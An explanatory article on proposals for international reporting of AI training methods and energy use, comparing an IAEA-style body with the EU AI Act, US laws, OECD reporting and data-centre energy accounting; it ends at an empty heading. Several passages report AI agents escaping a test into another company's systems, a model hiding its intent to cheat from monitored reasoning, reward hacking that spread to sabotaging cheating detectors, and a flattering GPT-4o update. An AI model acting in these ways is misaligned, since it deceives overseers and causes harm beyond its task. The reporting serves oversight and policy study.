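# Mandatory International Reporting of AI Training Methods and Energy Use, and the Case for an IAEA-Style Body

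## What would be reported, by whom and to whom

Mandatory international reporting of AI training would require the organisations that build the most capable AI models to tell an international institution how they train those models, how much energy they use, or both. Many supporters would model the institution on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

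In September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an international institution that would set AI standards and help with verification. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree by the following year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Where the scientists and the two Nordic leaders mentioned reporting, they meant reports of incidents,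 which is much narrower than a standing duty to report every large training run or a year's electricity use.

### Training runs, compute and energy

An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these through training, in which computers repeatedly process examples, measure the error in the model's output and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run is one continuous process of computation that produces or substantially changes a model. One product usually takes several runs, starting with a long one on text and other data, followed by shorter ones in which the model learns to follow instructions or learns by trial and error to carry out tasks. Anyone drafting a reporting requirement has to decide which of these runs count, and whether a run that stops and restarts is one run or two.

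Compute is the amount of calculation used, or, more loosely, the chips that perform it. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total for a run is a product of four numbers:

compute = number of chips × maximum speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the workload achieves. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each would together perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 58 days, so a regulator cannot tell from the total alone how many chips a developer has.

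The chips sit in a data centre, a building or group of buildings with its own power supply, cooling and network. One data centre can be used to train models, answer users' questions and run ordinary business software in the same week.

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, in watt-hours. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour, or 876,000 MWh if it runs at that rate for all 8,760 hours of a year. News reports on data centres often give capacity, the maximum power a site can draw. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta hold roughly two thirds of the capacity in a top-15 ranking by the financial firm Jefferies, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). That share indicates how large their sites are, but the electricity they used cannot be calculated from it.

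### Safety and the environment

People who want reporting for safety reasons want to know who is building what. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that developers design most safety tests, so governments depend on what the companies choose to disclose, according to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said the episode raised serious questions about how developers train agents, and the panel warned that current methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

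A report that answers this worry has to describe a single training run: its compute, its data, the tasks and rewards the developer used, the results of capability tests, and the precautions around the computers. It also has to come early, because AI systems can act outside their limits before they reach customers. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists several incidents from 2026 in which this happened, all during testing.

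The environmental motive for reporting is to know how much electricity, water and land AI uses and how much carbon it emits. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) describes how Guterres called on the large AI companies in June 2026 to publish all of these impacts and to commit to running their data centres on renewable power by 2030. Reports for this purpose would naturally cover a site or a company over a year. The figures would be nearly as useful if they arrived months later, and carbon accounting has little need to separate the electricity used to train models from the electricity used to answer questions.

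Safety and environmental reporting require different data. A dangerous model trained on hydroelectric power might barely appear in an environmental report. A huge data centre for streaming video would feature heavily in that report but be irrelevant to a safety regulator. The electricity figure is common to both kinds of reporting, since every calculation takes some energy.

### Five duties under one name

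"Reporting" can refer to any of five duties, and a person may support one and reject the next.

Developers can report information confidentially to an authority alone, or publish it for anyone to read, including rivals and criminals. The EU AI Act combines the two, requiring developers of general-purpose AI models to document technical details for regulators and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*.

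Neither case requires anyone to check the information. Verification means that someone other than the declarant tests whether a declaration is true, and a duty to have a declaration verified is additional to the duty to make it. Some checks can be done without a visit. For example, an official could compare a company's declared electricity use with its electricity supplier's records.

Admitting inspectors is a heavier obligation because the company must give outsiders access to its site, and perhaps to its logs and its staff's time, and they may see things unrelated to the declaration. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, points out in an opinion article that British and American government institutes already test frontier models, but they do so under voluntary agreements that a company can leave.

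Licensing differs from reporting because an authority can refuse permission, whereas a developer under a pure reporting duty can proceed once it has filed its declaration. Biometric Update reports that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes something similar to pure reporting for models with serious cyber capability. His proposal combines confidential notice to a regulator with risk assessment and limits on access, but has no licensing regime. Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, would go further and have governments block or withdraw models that fail mandatory tests, according to Business Standard. The IAEA has no such power over civilian reactors, which national regulators license, so an international body that approved training runs would need more power than the IAEA has.

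### Companies, states and the two tests of a declaration

A declaration is a formal statement of facts that a state or company must give to an authority. Which of the two has this duty matters a great deal, because treaties mostly bind states. If a treaty required reports on AI training, each government would have to pass a law requiring its companies to supply the facts, which it would then forward to the authority. In nuclear reporting, likewise, the plant operator keeps the records, and the state is responsible for the declaration sent to the IAEA.

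Information can go missing at either step. A company may mislead its government, which then passes on a false declaration in good faith. A government may also receive accurate figures and withhold some, most plausibly those about one of its own laboratories. Such a laboratory also counts as a frontier developer, which means any company or state body that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

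A declaration is correct if what it states is true. An inspector tests this by going to the declared items and measuring them.

A declaration is complete if it includes everything the declarant had to declare. To check for omissions, the inspector needs information from another source.

According to IAEA training slides, checking that a state's declaration is correct gives assurance that nobody has diverted the declared nuclear material, and checking that it is complete gives assurance that the state has no undeclared material. A state can hide a weapons programme even if every line of its declaration is correct.

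### The IAEA and the UN climate convention

The IAEA is an intergovernmental agency based in Vienna. Its Statute, which entered into force on 29 July 1957, tasks it with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). The second task grew with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which requires every party except the five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards. These are declarations, material accounts and inspections meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

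The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a 1992 treaty that entered into force in 1994. It has a secretariat in Bonn and no inspectorate. Each party uses agreed methods to calculate an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, then submits it. Outside experts review the submissions but have no authority to search power stations. The inventories record emissions by source, so emissions from generating electricity appear under power generation, and a data centre that buys its electricity from the grid has no separate entry.

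### What international law requires now

No international law known to be in force requires AI developers to report their training methods or energy use to an international body. The climate convention binds states and does not single out AI. Guterres's call for environmental disclosure is not binding, and neither are UN General Assembly resolutions in a matter like this. Even a mild resolution divides states. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The EU AI Act does bind companies, but the documents go to regulators inside the Union, and the Act covers only developers who want to operate in that market.

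The closest treaty duty is in the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on the steps it has taken to apply the convention to public bodies and private companies. A government could meet this duty without reporting any training runs or energy use.

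The convention's scope is also narrow. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because training comes before release, this exclusion removes most of what a safety report would contain. Article 25 still applies to research, and under it states exchange information about risks "as appropriate". The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

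The Council of Europe's AI convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but this doesn't oblige them to file reports. If the four missing ratifications had arrived on 30 November 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 March 2027, and the first national reports could have come as late as 2029.

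If any international text does contain a reporting duty for AI, a likely place is the charter of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body China promoted. The duty would bind only the countries that joined. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, counted 29 signatory countries at the organisation's launch in July 2026.

### An invented example

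A hypothetical developer has one data centre that can draw at most 100 MW, including cooling, and declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP for the past year. Its government passes the declaration to an international body, where an official has only the size of the site, the number of runs and the compute to work with. 10^25 FLOP is a realistic legal threshold, since the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds that level.

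The declaration is incorrect if the run actually took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether it is complete depends partly on the reporting threshold, the amount of compute above which a developer must declare a run. If the developer also carried out twenty runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, it could omit them under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but omitting them under a threshold of 10^24 would make the declaration badly incomplete.

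The official does not know how much electricity the site used, though it could have used at most 876,000 MWh. A separate environmental report would give the actual figure, but only for that site. If the developer also rented chips in another company's data centre, it could have carried out a second large training run there without adding to the electricity use recorded at its own site.

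## Reporting how a model was trained

The official in that example knows how much computation the developer used, but not what it was for. The same 10^25 FLOP could have produced a translator, a chatbot or a system that finds weaknesses in other people's software. The official would need a description of the training method to tell these apart, meaning the choices the developer made between collecting the data and releasing the model.

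### What a description of the method contains

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its calculations. Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so an expert learns very little from being told that a model is one. It is more useful to know whether the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a fraction of its parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion of them for each token. These numbers don't show what the model has learned, but an expert can use the smaller one to estimate how much computing power the model needs to run, and so how many copies the developer could run at once.

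The data reveal more, because an expert who knows the sources (web pages, books, code, users' conversations, the output of other models) can guess which languages and subjects the model handles well. What the developer removed can matter as much. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models lacked that knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such texts, though they could still use dangerous information that someone put in a prompt. A report that the developer filtered the data is therefore evidence about risk, but an expert would need the filter itself, or samples of the data, to find out whether the filter worked.

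For the long first run on text, engineers estimate compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

The factor of 6 comes from two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Lawmakers use compute as a threshold because more compute has generally gone with more capability among models trained in similar ways, though it doesn't show which capabilities a model has.

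The first training run, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token. Later runs train it with examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and trial and error. An expert who knows the order and size of these stages can see where the developer expected the model's abilities to come from, but not the failed attempts or the small experiments that led to the final training method. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and unreleased models. A report on each released model would miss most of that work.

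In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks show what the developer wanted the model to do. Thousands of exercises in breaking into computers, for example, would point to a cyber capability before anyone tested for it. The scoring rule, called the reward signal, can reveal other risks. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting and often stated in it that it would cheat. When the researchers penalised such statements, the model learned to leave them out and kept cheating. An official who knew that a developer had applied this penalty would trust the model's written reasoning less. But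 developers often don't know that a scoring rule has a loophole, and then even an honest report will omit it.

Developers also save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and test them. Comparing the results shows how quickly an ability is growing and which stage of training produced it. The results don't cover abilities that nobody tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) also found that frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

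### The European documentation duty

The EU AI Act requires developers to write much of this down. Its Article 53 applies to providers, the companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market under their own name. They must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists what the documentation must cover, including the "training methodologies and techniques", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise. For models with systemic risk, it must also cover evaluation results, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and adaptations such as fine-tuning.

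According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notification can arrive before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. DeepSeek's V3, trained with roughly a third of the threshold compute, would count as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it.

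Providers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Decoder reported that thirteen independent experts wrote it, and AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* dates that chapter to 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that had not signed as of January 2026. The Act's duties still apply to non-signatories that sell in the EU.

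The Code turns Annex XI into the *Model Documentation Form*, with different levels of detail for the AI Office, for national authorities and for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (about 20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
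| Training process (about 400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data (about 300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days, and days of chip use | A range | No |
| Compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

The AI Office's column contains enough information to catch some mistakes. The form's sample entries are 90 days of training, with 400,000 chip-days on Nvidia's A100 and 200,000 on its faster H100, which implies an average of about 6,700 chips in use. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If a provider entered those times but declared 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an official would have good reason to ask about the discrepancy.

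A check based on model size can fail because the form requires the total number of parameters but has no field for the number used for each token. With V3's total of 671 billion, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eighteen times too much. A provider could explain this in its description of the architecture, but the recommended length is 20 words. These checks also only test whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other, so a provider could pass with false numbers that fit together.

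The form is weakest on the parts of training most relevant to the safety concern. It has no separate field for reinforcement learning tasks, reward signals or tests on checkpoints. Any description of these has to go in the 400-word account of the training process, the 200-word explanation of the provider's main choices, or the fields on data. The form's example of a training process is under 80 words long and describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences. A provider could follow that example closely and an official still couldn't tell whether the model had been trained to break into computers.

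There is also a field for the energy used in training. Le Goff (2025) objects in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* that the Act largely neglects the energy models consume in use.

### Who receives the documents, and when

Downstream providers get their part of the form without asking. The AI Office has to request its part, state the legal basis and purpose, and limit the request to items strictly necessary for its task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. A company may therefore keep a completed form for years without an official reading it. The European Commission requires providers to send documents through a secure platform called EU SEND, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect the documents afterwards.

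The Code's safety and security chapter goes further for models with systemic risk. Providers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report when they place such a model on the market, including a high-level account of the training method and data. This is the closest Europe has to a standing report on training methods, though a company that hasn't signed can comply another way.

The public sees only a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. According to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the summary lists the main data collections. It is mainly useful to people who hold copyright in the data.

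These requirements do not fully apply to several groups of developers. Providers of free and open-source models need not keep the documentation for authorities unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute, and it then has to document only the modification. Article 53 does not cover models that are never placed on the EU market, but the Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, such as use in a process essential to a service for customers.

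### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require documents and further information. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

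The Commission used Article 91 within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), which Mätzler wrote as a representative of providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely.

Accounts also differ on how many companies received the requests. The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that about ten companies received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms were among the recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the total at more than thirty. Mondaq gives that number for the copyright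 requests alone, probably mistaking the total for the copyright figure.

The safety requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published their summaries of training content. In October the Commission also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks their models had carried out during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

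None of these accounts mentions a question about compute, training stages or reward signals. The Commission can demand information on all three from any provider on the EU market, but there is no public sign yet that it has done so.

### American reporting laws

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that began earlier in a model's development. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report planned as well as ongoing training, the security around it, who held the trained parameters, and the results of adversarial tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power.

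Under that order, officials would have learned of a large run before it began, which is not possible with a European form. The order was weaker on methods, since "activities related to training" could mean little more than the existence of a run and the security measures around it. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Biometric Update reports that the current federal process, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary.

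California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law covers more than the European one does before a model is released. The law doesn't require developers to describe how they trained a model.

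A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources, the number of data points and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law has no compute threshold and doesn't require developers to report training stages or rewards.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's frontier law. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it lets developers decide whether to disclose their training methods, so a developer could fully comply with both without disclosing what tasks it trained its model on.

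### The voluntary channel to the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, already receives reports from AI developers. In February 2025 it opened a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Any organisation that develops advanced AI may answer the framework's questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers.

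Twenty organisations filed in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese organisations, among them Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not file.

The companies wrote about how they identify risks, test models, protect them from theft and assign responsibility internally. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI largely described safety frameworks that they had already published. The questionnaire has questions about how the organisation maintains the quality of its training data and whether it discloses where the data come from, but none about a model's compute, size, training stages or reward signals. The answers include no such figures for individual runs.

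Each submission to the OECD's reporting framework describes an organisation and its practices, so a company could train five new models without changing its submission. The OECD doesn't verify the answers. Still, the framework shows that competing companies will answer the same questions for an intergovernmental body, at least when the questions are general and the answers can be mostly public already.

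### What developers disclose without a duty

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much companies make public. For the December 2025 edition, the researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that went into each company's flagship model, the model itself and its use. A company earns a point only for information that meets a stated standard of detail.

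The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM reached 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Training data and training compute, which a reporting law would most need to make developers disclose, were among the subjects on which the companies were most secretive. The drop since 2024 overstates the change in behaviour, because the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

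IBM's score shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM's models are well behind the frontier, so its disclosures are less useful to rivals than OpenAI's or Google's would be. Companies earn no points for documents they give the AI Office in confidence, so regulators may know a lot about a company with a low score.

Buyers have also begun to rate disclosure. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models for use in German public administration and included provider transparency among its criteria, partly because Article 53 had made documentation more relevant to public bodies.

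### Equal compute, different methods

Compute figures and written descriptions both work less well when a small change in method has a large effect. DeepSeek made its R1-Zero model by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of V3. The company reported that this took about 101,000 chip-hours, under 4% of the 2.8 million it had used for V3. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A report that gave compute to one significant figure would show the same amount for the model before and after this training.

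An even smaller change in training can alter a model's risk. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing how to exploit loopholes in programming tasks, then trained it on tasks with those loopholes. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and it also began to behave badly elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated as before, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. The two versions had practically the same architecture, data, compute and reward, and differed by about a sentence in the prompt.

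No official would think to require that sentence in advance, and a developer can't fit every detail of that size into 400 words. Evaluators can use a report on training methods to choose the right tests, but they still need to run them.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples made with R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with large-scale reinforcement learning.

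This training takes little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the rule of thumb gives about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba's pretraining on 18 trillion tokens took roughly two thousand times as much, about 3.5 × 10^24. An outside company that did the same training would fall far below the Commission's one-third threshold, so it normally wouldn't become a provider or have to supply any documentation.

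A developer that trained its own model from scratch on the answers of another model, the teacher, would have to complete the form, but the form covers this practice only in part. The field for model dependencies is for models that the developer has modified or fine-tuned, so it excludes a teacher whose answers the developer only collected. The teacher belongs in the description of data, where the developer must explain which models generated any synthetic data. The form has no field for the compute used to train the teacher, and the developer probably wouldn't know that figure. If collecting the answers had violated the teacher company's terms of service, the developer would also have a motive to describe them vaguely.

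### A method that changes after filing

Developers change their plans during training. *OPT* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that Meta's researchers manually restarted the training of OPT-175B, a language model, at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and that they also adjusted settings during the run. A report filed before that run would have been out of date within weeks, though mostly in ways that hardly matter for safety.

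Changes after release can matter more. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. It later said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

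Under the EU Act, a provider must keep its documentation current throughout the model's life, and the form has a version number and a date. Signatories to the Code also agree to keep old versions for ten years, so an investigator could work out what had changed. But the AI Office doesn't automatically receive each new version, and a fault like GPT-4o's can appear and disappear before anyone requests the documentation.

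An international reporting rule would need its own trigger for a new filing. A trigger based on added compute would have missed the GPT-4o update. One based on any change of reward would have caught it, but would also cover many harmless adjustments and overwhelm the receiving office with filings. Requiring a filing when test results change markedly would avoid both problems, but only if the developer had run the right test, and OpenAI's release checks at the time included no specific test for flattery.

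## Reporting energy use as an environmental account

Data centres already meter their electricity, but a company filling in the energy field of the EU's Model Documentation Form still has to decide which training runs, which equipment and how much of the building to count. Two companies can make these choices honestly and report figures that aren't comparable.

### One model, four energy figures

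DeepSeek's R1 model shows how much it matters which stages of training are counted. DeepSeek said training R1 cost about $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and news reports treated this as evidence that competitive models had become cheap. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) notes that the figure covers only the final stage and leaves out the training of V3, the model R1 was built from.

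DeepSeek priced each chip-hour at $2, so the sum corresponds to 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. An H800 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts (kW), but the server around it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Nvidia rates a comparable eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip.

Besides powering its computing equipment, a data centre uses energy for cooling and loses some in its power supply. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) gives an EU average of 1.36, or 36 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of overhead for every 100 kWh of computing.

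| What the figure for R1 includes | Energy |
|---|---|
| Chips, final stage only | 103 MWh |
| Chips, final stage and V3 | 2,060 MWh |
| Whole servers, final stage and V3 | 3,760 MWh |
| Whole building at a PUE of 1.36, final stage and V3 | 5,110 MWh |

The last figure is about fifty times the first. It would fall to 4,100 MWh at a PUE of 1.09, the average Google reports for its own data centres.

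Even the 5,110 MWh figure excludes experiments, since DeepSeek stated that its chip-hours for V3 don't include earlier research and test runs. If most of a developer's research compute goes to experiments and unreleased models, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, including them would more than double the total.

All four figures are also estimates. They assume that every chip and server drew its maximum power throughout, so actual use was probably lower. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) assumes that servers answering users' questions draw 70% of their rated maximum, and also tests 40% and 90%. A report that doesn't distinguish measured from estimated energy could therefore be very inaccurate even if everyone involved was honest.

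### From electricity to carbon

A company can calculate the emissions from its electricity use in two ways. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the site. A market-based figure uses the emissions of the generators from which the company has bought power or certificates. A company on a coal-heavy grid can report market-based emissions of zero if it buys enough certificates from wind farms.

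The emissions from training a model depend heavily on the grid that powers it. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) lists published estimates of 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training OpenAI's GPT-3, and 433 MWh and 24.7 tonnes for BLOOM, an open model that researchers trained in France. GPT-3 used about three times as much electricity but caused about 22 times the emissions. Different methods explain some of the gap, but most of it comes from France's nuclear power. The 5,110 MWh in the R1 example would produce about 2,190 tonnes at GPT-3's emissions per MWh and 290 tonnes at BLOOM's.

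Market-based figures can also move in the opposite direction from electricity use. In 2024 Google's data centres used 27% more electricity than in 2023, but their reported emissions fell by 12%, partly because Google had bought more clean energy. Microsoft's reported emissions from purchased electricity rose by 945% between 2024 and 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). Electricity use at a company of that size doesn't grow tenfold in a year, so most of the increase probably reflects a change in the clean power it could count.

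The organisations behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate emissions, have proposed that companies keep reporting both location-based and market-based emissions, with stricter rules for market-based claims. The location-based figure better reflects the burden on a grid, while companies get credit in the market-based figure for buying clean power. Neither emissions figure can replace a figure for electricity use.

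### The EU's figure for each model

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure may derive it from the compute it used, but the result then depends on the provider's assumptions. If it assumes its chips ran at 30% utilisation when they ran at 40%, it will report a third too much energy.

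The Model Documentation Form narrows this item to the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, with a short description of the method. A provider that rents its chips may be unable to estimate this because the cloud company won't share the necessary information. The provider can then state what information is missing. The Commission has the power to set a common measurement method. Until it does, an official who wants to compare two providers has to read both descriptions and redo the calculations.

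The public doesn't see the figure, and the AI Office sees it only on request.

### The EU's register of data centres

A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive (revised in 2023), requires operators to report every year on each data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. That threshold is low, at 1/200 the size of the 100 MW site in the earlier example. The reports include total energy, water and renewable energy use, and the figures go into a European database. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

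The first reports were due in September 2024. The Commission's consultants used them to calculate an average PUE of 1.36 and an average water use of 0.58 litres per kWh of computing. Sites above 10 MW were more energy-efficient, with a PUE of 1.21. Onitiu and colleagues treat these averages as approximations because the data are far from comprehensive, and operators who report may well run better sites than those who don't.

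Their main objection is to the ratios. Suppose a site uses 100 MWh for computing and 36 MWh for overhead. If more efficient servers do the same work with 80 MWh and overhead stays the same, the total falls from 136 to 116 MWh, but the PUE worsens from 1.36 to 1.45. If the operator doubles computing to 200 MWh and spends 60 MWh on overhead, the total rises to 260 MWh, but the PUE improves to 1.30. An operator who wants a better PUE therefore has a reason to build a bigger site. Total energy doesn't have this flaw, and the directive also requires operators to report it.

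The database also doesn't separate AI from other computing, and it covers only the EU. It therefore leaves out the United States and China, which accounted for 45% and 25% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, according to Tanner and colleagues.

### The dispute over secrecy

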